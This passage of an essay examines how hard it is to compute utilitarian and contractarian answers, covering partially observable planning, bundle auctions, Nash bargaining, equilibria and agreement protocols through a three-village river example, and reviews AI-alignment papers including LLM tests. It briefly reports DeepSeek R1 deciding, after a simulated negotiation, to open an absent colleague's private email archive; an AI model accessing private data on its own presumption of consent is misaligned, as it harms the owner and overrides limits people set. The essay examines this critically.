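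Rare disasters make welfare hard to add up even without such evidence. The simulations would probably also miss a one-in-a-million chance that a new dam will burst. A utilitarian can't ignore that chance if thousands of people live below the dam, because a small probability multiplied by a very large loss may change the decision.

The villagers also have to find out which causes belong in the diagram. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models someone who acts, sees part of the result and revises her beliefs about what causes what. She may never reach the right beliefs, even after infinitely many attempts, because the results she sees when she acts on a false belief may fit it. For example, if Lower's farmers flood their fields every spring because they think it kills pests, they never see a spring without flooding and may never learn that the pests would have died anyway.

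### Planning when you can't see everything

Many decisions come in a series. Each week the villages might have to decide whether to open the gate of a reservoir, whose level also depends on the rain. This is a Markov decision process if the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action.

If everyone can see the level, the villages can plan backwards. They first work out the best decision for each level in the final week, then use those results for the week before, and so on. Ten levels, two actions and 20 weeks give 400 combinations, each with ten possible next levels to consider, so the villages need at most 4,000 small calculations. Polynomial-time methods for such problems already existed when *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) examined the case where the planner can't fully observe the state.

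Suppose the gauge breaks, and the villagers can see only whether the field beside the reservoir is damp or dry. A damp field means something different after three dry weeks than after three damp ones, so the best decision may depend on everything they have seen. After 20 weeks there are 1,048,576 possible histories, and a complete policy has to cover all of them. The villagers may also want to spend a day measuring the level, which delays other work but could improve every later decision.

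Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete, like working out who can force a win at Go. Stenseke reports that finding the best policy is undecidable if there is no final week. Planning also gets harder if each village sees only its own fields and must act without hearing from the others. No polynomial-time method can then exist, whether or not P = NP.

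Finding a policy close to the best is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, fast methods can't guarantee a result within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best. Some of these results assume that P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture. The villages could also consider only policies with short descriptions. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this probably makes the problem easier, but still intractable in general. Even working out how well one such policy would do can be hard.

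### Sharing out things that can't be divided

Welfare also depends on who gets what. There are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to divide 30 different tools among 30 households, one each, but this is another pairing problem with a fast solution. If each household can put a value on each tool, a standard method finds the division with the greatest total value in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of households.

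The problem becomes much harder when people value bundles. Say that Upper values a pump and a pipe together at 6 points, Middle values the pipe and a tank at 7, and Lower values the tank and a cart at 6. None of them has any use for part of a bundle. If we serve the highest value first, Middle gets the pipe and the tank, and the total is 7. If we leave Middle out and serve Upper and Lower, we get the best total, 12. With many households, finding the most valuable set of bundles that don't overlap is NP-hard.

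Finding the greatest total welfare can be hard even with two people. *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) studies sales of data for language models to consult. It points out that with one bidder we can hand over everything, but with two the problem is NP-hard. The paper also gives a fast method that guarantees a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the greatest total for any number of bidders.

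How good a guarantee we can get depends on how the goods work together. For people who get extra value from groups of up to r goods, *Combinatorial Auctions with Restricted Complements* (2012) gives a fast randomised method that achieves at least 1/r of the best total on average. No fast method can do much better for large r unless P = NP. Simpler methods may do far worse. Suppose Upper values a pump at 10 points, and Lower values it at 1 point for each of the 99 pipes that come with it. A method that hands out one item at a time would probably give the pump to Upper and end with a total of 10, when 99 was possible.

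Maximizing total welfare is easier when each extra item is worth less to people the more they already have. Even then, according to *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012), no method can guarantee more than about 82 per cent of the best total unless people exchange an exponential amount of information.

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents a result by Noam Nisan that if people may value bundles in any way at all, even a very weak approximation requires exponential communication. A faster computer wouldn't help because the difficulty is in telling the planner what people want. With 30 tools there are more than a billion bundles, and no household could say how much it values each one.

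### When people gain by misreporting

People may also lie about their welfare. If the villages choose the plan with the largest total of reported welfare, Lower can report 10 points for the equal rota instead of 6. This raises the equal rota's total to 22, above the exemption's 21. Upper can then exaggerate how much the exemption is worth, and soon the reports can no longer be used to measure anyone's welfare.

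When people can pay, economists can remedy this by charging each person for the loss their presence causes the others. Suppose Upper values a single pump at 7, Middle at 5 and Lower at 4. Upper gets the pump and pays 5, because Middle would otherwise have had it. Upper can't lower the price by reporting less, and would lose the pump if it reported less than 5. Middle could win by reporting 8, but would then pay 7 for something worth 5 to it.

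To use this rule with bundles, the planner must solve the NP-hard problem of finding the best total exactly. With an approximate method, the same payments may reward lying. Other auctions encourage honesty by finding out which bundle each person would choose at given prices. But *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* proves that, in its setting, no polynomial-time method can always find that bundle unless P = NP.

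Payments cause a problem for utilitarians in particular. A rich household may outbid a poor one that would get more welfare from the pump, so we would need an interpersonal comparison to turn their bids into welfare.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Even honest people can report only what they know. In a paper published in 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that this leaves consequentialists with almost no idea which actions are right. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* explains, many actions affect who will be born, and those people's lives affect others for as long as the human race survives. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell which it is. Lenman adds that a consequentialist couldn't even tell that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since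 it too changed who was born. Because we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Greaves accepts much of this in *Cluelessness*. Her example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people slightly, which delays others, and someone may then conceive a different child that evening. She argues that such effects don't fade like ripples on a pond, because the different child will have a whole life and perhaps descendants.

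She also denies that the good and bad effects will cancel out. They behave more like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one point, the total will on average be about 80 points from zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit of helping someone across a road.

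Greaves replies that we can still compare expected consequences. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her on the pavement, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel in the expected value, though not in what actually happens. We can then decide by the effects we can foresee.

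This reply uses the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probability to possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers depending on how we list the possibilities. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half if you list "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you list ten colours. Greaves answers that the principle only needs restrictions. It still seems right for a coin we know nothing about, and for two stories that mirror each other. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that we can't defend the principle independently, but argues that we couldn't make rational decisions of any kind without it.

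Greaves thinks some cases are harder. Charities that distribute bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, which probably affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't assume that they balance.

She considers representing our uncertainty by a set of probability assignments instead of just one. Suppose giving bednets has higher expected value than not giving on some assignments and lower on others. A liberal rule permits an action unless some alternative is better on every assignment, so it permits both options and doesn't help us choose. A restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative is better on any assignment, so it forbids both giving and not giving.

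The villages may face the same difficulty. The exemption could help Upper grow into a town with a hospital, or it could drive young people out of Lower until the irrigation system falls apart. More research might show which is more likely, but more computing power alone would not. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves can't separate simple cases from complex ones in this way, and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes. Her distinction seems useful at the extremes, since we know a lot about how population affects people's lives and nothing about which pedestrian will have a dictator among their descendants. It is less clear where to draw the line between simple and complex cases.

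In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) questions whether there is always a fact about what would have happened if we had acted differently. If there isn't, even Stenseke's oracle would sometimes have no answer.

### What the shortcuts guarantee

Stenseke objects that if we settle for a guaranteed fraction of the best total, we have to say how close is close enough, and this may vary from case to case. A guarantee of 63 per cent wouldn't help the villages choose between their three plans, because both rotas achieve 86 per cent of the exemption's total.

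These percentages also depend on where we put zero. If we subtract 5 points from every village's payoff, the rotas total 3 and the exemption 6, so the rotas achieve only 50 per cent. Harsanyi's utilities have no natural zero, so we have to decide what level of welfare counts as zero before we can use such a guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't determine who bears the shortfall.

Another shortcut uses the structure of the problem, which can give an exact answer quickly. In *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, Suermondt and Cooper study a method for networks in which some variables affect others by more than one route. The method fixes the values of a few variables so that the rest become easy to handle, then repeats the calculation for every combination of those values. Fixing five yes-or-no variables requires 32 easy calculations. Choosing the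 best variables to fix is NP-hard, so they give a fast method that looks for a small set but does not guarantee the smallest.

This works only if the real problem has the assumed structure. The villages could simplify their network by leaving out the link between Upper's canal and Lower's wells, but if the canal does feed the wells, they will get an exact answer for a model that doesn't match the river. Some simplifications don't even save much time. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding the most probable state of a network remains NP-hard under various restrictions on its shape.

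*Combinatorial Walrasian Equilibrium* (Feldman 2013) shows how prices can help when goods are sold in bundles. A seller can always package and price the goods so that buyers' own choices produce at least half of the greatest possible welfare. But to compute such packages and prices quickly, the seller must first find a good allocation, and the result is then guaranteed to keep at least half of that allocation's welfare.

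Rules of thumb have no mathematical guarantee. The long experience that Mill thought they were based on is often better evidence than a new calculation based on guesses, but it is weaker when conditions change. For example, a rule that worked well in the valley for a century may fail once the glacier above it has melted.

We could also combine welfare calculations with other kinds of moral reasoning, and give the calculations less weight where they are less reliable. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. The robot can accurately predict that it would save one person in the right-hand room, but it lacks the resources to make a reliable prediction about the left-hand room. The paper proposes giving utilitarianism its usual weight when the robot evaluates the right-hand room and less weight when it evaluates the left-hand one.

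This can make the robot choose an option that every theory scores lower. Suppose utilitarianism gives the left-hand room 10 points and the right-hand room 9, while a second theory gives them 2 and 1. With equal weights, the left-hand room wins by 6 to 5. If we reduce utilitarianism's weight to 0.2 for the left-hand room only, and give the second theory the other 0.8, that room's score falls to 3.6. The robot then chooses the right-hand room, although both theories score the left-hand room higher. The paper argues that this isn't necessarily a fault, and compares it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when we combine the groups.

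## Why finding and keeping an agreement is hard to compute

Contractarians need terms that every party would accept, rather than the plan with the greatest total welfare. The villages could find such terms with a few multiplications because they had only three plans to compare. In a larger negotiation, the parties may be unable to work out which terms a bargaining rule selects. They also need terms that everyone will keep even if nobody can punish a breach, and they may first have to settle the facts. A computer that did one of these jobs quickly might not help with the others.

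### Finding the terms

Bargaining is easiest over something the villages can divide as finely as they like, such as 24 hours of water a day. Suppose an hour is worth one point to each village, and the fallbacks are those of case two. Nash's rule gives each village its fallback and splits the remaining 17 points equally, so Upper gets 10⅔ hours and the others get 6⅔ each.

With many goods that the villages value differently, the answer is less obvious, but a computer can still find it. Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, assumes that a party's payoff from each good grows in proportion to its share. If party i gets a payoff of vᵢ and has a fallback of cᵢ, the best division maximises

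log(v₁ − c₁) + log(v₂ − c₂) + … + log(vₙ − cₙ).

This selects the same division as the product of the gains, but it is easier to search. If two divisions are possible, so is the one halfway between them, and its score is at least the average of their scores. A division that no small change can improve is therefore the best one, and a computer that keeps improving the score will approach it. Vazirani's method finds it exactly in polynomial time. It also tests whether any division would leave everyone above their fallback, and gives a proof if none would. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) obtains exact polynomial-time solutions for most of the matching markets it studies.

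Engineers have met the same problem when sharing a wireless channel among phones and letting users set a minimum rate, which works like a fallback. Vazirani reports that this made a standard uphill method unstable, because it had to divide by each user's gain, which could be close to zero or negative partway through the calculation.

Tools are harder to share than water because a tool is no use in pieces. Suppose two households must divide five tools, which both value at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 points. Every division has a total of 30, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. (If the households valued the tools differently, a utilitarian could give each tool to whoever valued it most.) But Nash's rule, with fallbacks of zero, requires the split to be as equal as possible. The best split gives one household the tools worth 8 and 7 and the other household the rest, for a product of 15 × 15 =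 225. If we instead hand out the tools in order of value, always to the household that has less so far, the totals are 17 and 13, and the product is only 221.

We can quickly check every way of sharing five tools, but deciding whether a long list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) notes that maximising the product of everyone's utilities is therefore NP-hard, even when everyone values the goods identically.

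Researchers have looked for fast methods that come close to the best product of the payoffs. They usually judge a method by the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the nth root of the product for n parties. Richard Cole and Vasilis Gkatzelis found the first method that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best geometric mean when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) gives a method that guarantees about 69 per cent. For three parties, that guarantees about a third of the best product.

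No one improved on that figure for over eight years, until Viswanathan's *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026) did so by a tiny amount, which Viswanathan puts at roughly 10⁻⁸⁰, according to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026). No fast method can guarantee more than about 93.5 per cent unless P = NP. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (2026) lowers this limit to 92.9 per cent, but only by assuming another unproved conjecture. Nobody knows where between 69 and 93 per cent the best guarantee of a fast method lies.

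The guarantees get worse when the goods interact. If each extra tool is worth less to a household that already has many, the best known guarantee is about 28 per cent of the best result, for a version that lets some parties count for more than others. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) proves that even approximating the best result is NP-hard when tools are worth more together, like a pump and its pipe.

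All these guarantees for indivisible goods concern the product of payoffs, whereas Nash's bargaining rule multiplies gains over fallbacks. Suppose each household has a fallback of 14.5. Then only the equal split leaves both with a gain, and the household that gets 13 would refuse the split of 17 and 13. If a fast method could always find any acceptable division, even a poor one, when one exists, we could use it to check quickly whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Unless P = NP, no such method exists, so no fast method can guarantee any fraction of the best product of gains.

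The bargainers also need to know each other's true fallbacks. Under Nash's rule, Upper gets better terms if its fallback is higher, so it can gain by exaggerating how well it would do without an agreement.

### Terms that nobody gains by breaking

Without a court to enforce the terms, they will last only if honoring them is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This differs from the Nash bargaining solution, though both come from John Nash. The grain pact is not an equilibrium if the villages deal with each other only once, because Upper gains by keeping the grain.

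An equilibrium may require the parties to be unpredictable. Suppose Lower can watch Upper's sluice at night but loses some sleep by doing so. The table gives Upper's payoff first, then Lower's.

| | Lower watches | Lower sleeps |
|---|---|---|
| Upper keeps the rota | 6, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Upper cheats | 2, 5 | 10, 2 |

If Lower always watched, Upper would keep the rota, and Lower would then prefer to sleep. But if Lower always slept, Upper would cheat. In the only equilibrium, Lower watches on a random half of the nights and Upper cheats on a random quarter. Upper then averages 6 whether or not it cheats, and Lower averages 5 whether or not it watches.

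Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium of this kind. So we can't use the usual method of showing that one is hard to find, which is to show that it is hard to tell whether one exists. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find.

Imagine a huge maze of one-way passages, in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. You can never return to a room you have visited, because the first room has no entrance and you have already used the only entrance to each of the others. The maze is finite, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But there may be exponentially many rooms on the way, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such maze.

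A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when there are three or more players. With that many players, the exact probabilities may be irrational numbers, so the result concerns close approximations. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two players. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because PPAD problems might have fast methods even if P ≠ NP.

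The villages want an equilibrium that keeps the river flowing, but the dry river could be an equilibrium too, because a village that expects the others to draw freely may have no reason to hold back. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to tell whether even a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a given payoff.

In 2008, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to turn a logic puzzle into a game in which each of two players either names part of a proposed solution or opts out. Both opting out is an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone, but it gives them very little. They can do well in equilibrium only if the parts they name fit together into a solution, since otherwise one of them could gain by exploiting a mistake. Anyone who could quickly find an equilibrium with close to the greatest total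 welfare could therefore quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution. So unless P = NP, no fast method can reliably find an equilibrium that is even close to the best.

Hobbes expected covenant-breakers to suffer later, when nobody would deal with them. The prospect of later punishment can make an equilibrium easier to find. In 2005 Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a fast method for finding one when two players meet repeatedly. But Christian Borgs and colleagues showed in 2008 that with three or more players the problem is in general as hard as it is for a game played once. One difficulty is that Middle and Lower can threaten Upper only by working out together how to hold its payoff down, and finding the harshest joint threat is NP-hard.

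A shared signal can help more. Suppose Upper and Lower draw from a narrow canal. If both wait for it to fill, each gets 6. If only one waits, the one that draws gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both draw at once, both get 0. When they choose independently and use the same strategy, the equilibrium is for each to draw a third of the time, and each gets about 4.67 on average.

Suppose a bell-ringer has three cards, which say "both wait", "only Upper draws" and "only Lower draws". He picks one at random and tells each village only what it should do. A village told to draw knows that the other is waiting, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by waiting. A village told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to be waiting or drawing, so it averages 4 by obeying and would average 3.5 by drawing. Both villages therefore do best to follow his advice, and each gets an average of 5. Adding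 a second "both wait" card would raise the average to 5.25, the highest that any deck can achieve without giving a village a reason to disobey.

Robert Aumann introduced this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. To find one, we choose a probability for each card so that no village gains by disobeying. These conditions and the total welfare are both linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total welfare in polynomial time, as Gilboa and Zemel pointed out. In a Nash equilibrium, each village randomises independently, so the conditions involve products of unknown probabilities, and linear programming no longer works.

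With many parties, the list of cards becomes very long. Thirty villages with two choices each would need more than a billion cards. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden gave a fast method for finding a correlated equilibrium in many large games, but finding the one with the greatest total can still be NP-hard. The villages also need a bell-ringer they can all trust, and Upper has a reason to bribe him.

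### Coming to agree about the facts

Lower's farmers expect a drought and Middle's don't, so they may disagree about the rota even if they want the same thing. In 1976 Aumann proved that such disagreements can't last under certain conditions. Suppose two honest, perfectly rational people start with a common prior, meaning they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world, and then learn different things. If their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

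In 2005 Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long it would take them to get there. Lower and Middle take turns to announce the probability of a drought, and each revises its estimate after hearing the other's. Aaronson showed that about

1 / (δε²)

messages are enough for their estimates to be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. If both numbers are 0.1, this is about 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. It makes no difference how much the farmers know, and each message can be as short as two bits.

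The proof uses the average of the squared estimates. As long as the estimates have at least a δ chance of being more than ε apart, each message raises this average by at least δε². The average can't exceed 1, because the estimates are probabilities, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. If N people pass messages along a network where any two are at most d steps apart, about Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough. For three villages in a row along a river, N is 3 and d is 2, so this is 12/(δε²) messages.

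Real conversations don't go like this. Suppose Middle puts the chance of a drought at 5 per cent and Lower replies that it is 90 per cent. If both are as rational as the theorem requires, Lower should expect Middle's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, but few people expect their reply to move a neighbour's estimate that far.

Working out the estimates can also take far longer than announcing them. Aaronson gives a method for people with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he admits it isn't practical. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), his method also relies on being able to compute and sample from correctly updated probabilities, which is often hard in itself.

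Aaronson had expected complexity to explain why honest people disagree, but he concluded that it is not a major barrier to agreement and that we should look at their priors instead. He also doubts that we have good reason to keep different priors. If Lower's farmers are gloomy because their grandparents lost three harvests, we can treat those harvests as evidence that Middle should consider too. We can do the same with whatever first made the two villages differ. Middle therefore has good reason to take Lower's gloom seriously, but the villages still have no common prior to calculate with.

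Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies what happens without one. He is interested in people and AI systems that need to agree about what the systems should aim for. N parties consider M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The parties agree when, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

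M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. This is true even if everyone is honest and perfectly rational, has unlimited computing power and can send messages without errors.

The bound alone is no great obstacle for a valley of three villages. With ten objectives and an ε of 0.01, and ignoring the constant factor, it comes to about 600 bits, which is less than a short paragraph of text. For eight billion people and a single objective, it comes to about 4 × 10²⁰ bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but that holds only if the number of objectives is enormous. People may be able to agree on a short list that covers most of what they care about, and Nayebi recommends looking for one.

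Different priors can make things much worse. For a class of methods in which the parties first construct a common prior and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly, Nayebi's bound becomes

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the priors are and D is the number of possible states. If the state of the valley depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, D is more than a billion. Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds within about MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, so agreement is at least possible.

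He calculates that two agents with limited computing power, a common prior and very loose standards could need a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long. This is an upper limit for one method, and a better method might need far fewer steps. However, he proves that without a common prior, methods of this type sometimes need a number of samples that grows exponentially with D, because they can miss rare states on which the parties disagree.

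Even a quick agreement may be worth little. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies people who all want the same outcome but have different information. One of its examples works like a lock on a shared reservoir. The villages Upper and Lower each know a random digit, and the lock opens if they enter the last digit of the sum. Opening it with a 0 earns a tiny bonus. All ten answers look equally likely to each village, so both propose 0 to get the bonus. They agree immediately, and neither has heard anything that would change its mind, but they will be right only one time in ten. If they told each other their digits, they could open the lock every time.

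An agreement is lasting if further reports of what each party thinks best would never change anyone's mind. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that such an agreement can't be arbitrarily bad. Suppose payoffs are never negative, and the two parties could get a payoff of α by sorting all the possible combinations of what they observe into z groups, in a way that short messages can convey, and choosing one action for each group. Lasting agreement then gives them at least α/√z on average. The lock needs about 100 groups, and √100 is 10, so lasting agreement succeeds at least about one time in ten.

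Lasting agreement can also be slow to reach. Suppose Upper and Lower each read a gauge with 100 marks. They know that the readings are either the same or one mark apart, and they want to find out which. If each village reports only whether it thinks the readings match, one with a reading in the middle of the scale will keep saying that they probably don't. Each round of reports may rule out only the two marks at the ends, so the process can take about 50 rounds. If each village instead said whether its reading was odd or even, they could finish in one round.

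If a short conversation exists that would lead to a good decision, a polynomial-time method can design a conversation that does almost as well. That conversation may need exponentially more bits than the shortest one, but the number of bits doesn't depend on how many things each party might have observed. For perfect decisions, no polynomial-time method can avoid this exponential growth in general unless P = NP.

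These results assume that everyone gets the same payoff. Upper and Lower both want the lock to open, but they don't both want the equal rota, so in a negotiation each has reason to keep quiet or mislead the other. Even if all three villages agreed that a drought was coming, they would still have to decide who should go without water.

### What the contract leaves out

Suppose the villages do sign the grain pact. It requires Upper to deliver grain after the harvest, but doesn't cover what happens if hail destroys half the crop, or if Middle has broken its own sluice and used less water than expected. Economists call such a contract incomplete. The villagers can't foresee everything that might happen, and even if they could, there would be too many combinations to write down. They may also leave out a clause because no outsider could check whether its conditions were met.

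When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody still has to decide what to do. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters for this reason, because the owner of an asset can use it in any way the contract doesn't exclude. If Upper owns the sluice, Upper will decide whether to open it in an emergency the contract doesn't mention, so the other villages should consider this before they sign.

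Adding detail to a rule doesn't always improve it. In their proposal for AI systems, Levine and colleagues discuss a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". A doctor rushing to a patient in an ordinary car should probably be able to enter, and an ambulance driver on the way to a party probably shouldn't. A sign that covered every such case would be too long to read, so people have to interpret the short one, often by asking what those who made the rule would have agreed to.

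But this replaces a real agreement with a hypothetical one, and we have to specify who the imaginary bargainers are. Levine and colleagues imagine rational people with perfect information and unlimited time to think. Suppose a farmer in Lower would refuse the weighted rota because he fears a drought that isn't coming. An ideal version of him would know it isn't coming and might sign. We also have to decide whether the ideal farmer keeps his dislike of risk, or his belief that a river belongs to everyone along it. We need to remove enough to correct his mistakes, but not so much that the real farmer has no clear reason to feel bound by the result.

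The bargainers also need an aim. Levine and colleagues use the Nash product, but they acknowledge alternatives such as the total benefit or the terms that nobody could reasonably reject. These can lead to different plans for the river, and we can't determine which idealisation to use by adding computing power.

### Cheaper stand-ins for bargaining

Levine and colleagues accept that ideal bargaining is usually infeasible. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, they propose that an AI system should have several less demanding methods and choose among them case by case. They think people already do something similar. The methods differ in whether anyone actually negotiates and in how much each result covers.

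| What the method settles | People negotiate | Someone simulates a negotiation | Someone reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Those affected meet and bargain | Virtual bargaining | Precedent |
| How much weight each person's welfare gets | A health authority negotiates how to share its budget | Inferring how much weight a choice would seem to give each person | Stored weights |
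| A rule for many cases | A legislature negotiates a law | Universalisation | Stored rules |

In virtual bargaining, the system models what each affected person wants and works out what they would agree to. Universalisation takes less computation because it relies on simple assumptions about how the bargaining would go. Applying a stored rule takes even less, and the system can return to a method that needs more computation when circumstances change. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, the reason for the rule no longer applies that night.

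To choose a method m, the system should maximise the expected value of

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x) − C(m, x).

Here x is the plan the method leads to, Δuᵢ(x) is party i's gain from x compared with having no agreement, and C is the burden of using the method, such as computing time or the trouble of asking people questions.

Suppose that in case one a stored rule would lead to the weighted rota, which has a Nash product of 81, and a simulated negotiation would lead to the equal rota, which has a product of 125. If we subtract 1 point for the computation the rule needs and 60 for the computation the simulation needs, the rule scores higher, by 80 to 65. If we subtracted only 20 for the simulation, the simulation would score higher, by 105 to 80.

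Unlike Nash's rule, this formula requires us to compare one village's points with another's. If we multiply all of Lower's numbers by four, the two products become 324 and 500. The simulation now scores higher, 440 to 323, even at a cost of 60, although nothing about the villages has changed. Subtracting a cost from a product of gains requires a common scale for both, and Levine and colleagues don't say where it would come from.

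The system also has to predict how well each method will do without first running the one that needs the most computation. In their experiments, Levine and colleagues replaced the formula with a simple instruction that told language models to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to apply a rule.

They developed this instruction on 130 short stories. In a typical story, a stranger offers Hank money to do something to a neighbour's property while the neighbour is away and can't be reached. In the hard cases, the damage is small and the reward is huge, such as a million dollars for replacing one flower with a plastic one. In the easy cases, the damage is serious and the reward is small, such as ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains. They then tested four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) on 240 stories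 about AI assistants, half easy and half hard.

Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but used the most computation. Telling models to choose a method gave high accuracy with a moderate amount of computation, and it helped o4-mini most. Models that answered yes or no without guidance on how to reason used little computation and were reasonably accurate, but less so on the hard cases.

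The results show that the models could follow these instructions and match the effort to the case, but they are much weaker evidence that the answers were close to an ideal agreement. Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, by asking what would benefit everyone involved. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and to keep it in every easy one. They also told the models that simulated a negotiation to treat its outcome as the moral answer, so these models unsurprisingly agreed with them. They acknowledge that future tests need more varied and representative cases.

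Another problem with Hank's million dollars is that nothing makes him share it once the stranger has gone. Ideal bargainers would make the deal, because the neighbour would gladly give up a flower for a share of the money. But in the story Hank can use the money however he likes, so he is in the same position as Upper after the harvest. A simulated agreement may justify breaking the rule only if Hank will also keep his side of a bargain that the neighbour never heard about.

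We can sometimes tell how close an approximation is to the ideal result. In a small case, we can calculate the ideal and compare the two. In a larger one, we may be able to calculate a limit that no result can exceed. If the two households could saw their tools into pieces, the best product would be 225, so no division of whole tools can have a higher one. The quick division into 17 and 13 has a product of 221, so we know without searching further that it achieves at least 98 per cent of the best product possible with whole tools.

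But we can do this only if we know everyone's payoffs, and in a simulated negotiation we have to guess them. In one of the test stories, an AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who can't be reached. Without it, a project that would bring the team bonuses and job security will be late. DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it had to follow rules, but after simulating a negotiation it decided that Chloe would consent. If she says when she gets back that she would have refused, the model was wrong about the real Chloe, but its defender could still claim that she would have agreed with perfect information and unlimited time to think. That claim is testable only if someone specifies in advance what would count as evidence against it.

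## Whether voting or mediation can replace the three

The villagers could vote on the three plans, or have a mediator help them find terms that everyone will support, instead of working out what ideal bargainers would accept. In a vote, Upper would rank the exemption first and the equal rota last, while Middle and Lower would do the opposite. The equal rota would therefore beat either of the other plans by two villages to one. The villages would have a decision within minutes, without stating a maxim, adding up welfare or finding out anyone's fallback.

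### When majorities go round in circles

Voting doesn't always go so smoothly. Suppose the villages can afford only one project: a pond, a weir or a new lining for the canal.

| Village | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Pond | Lining | Weir |
| Middle | Lining | Weir | Pond |
| Lower | Weir | Pond | Lining |

Upper and Lower prefer the pond to the lining, Upper and Middle prefer the lining to the weir, and Middle and Lower prefer the weir to the pond. Whatever the villages choose, two of them would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. In a cycle like this, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. If the villages first choose between the pond and the lining, the pond wins but then loses to the weir. Starting with the lining and the weir leads to the pond, and starting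 with the weir and the pond leads to the lining.

Preferences are single-peaked if we can line up the options so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majorities then can't form a cycle. Conitzer adds in *Social Choice for Moral AI* that choosing the median voter's favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie. The river plans fit this pattern if we put the weighted rota in the middle, but the three projects can't be lined up this way.

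The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a ranking, without cycles, whatever the voters' rankings are.
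- **Weak Pareto principle:** if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
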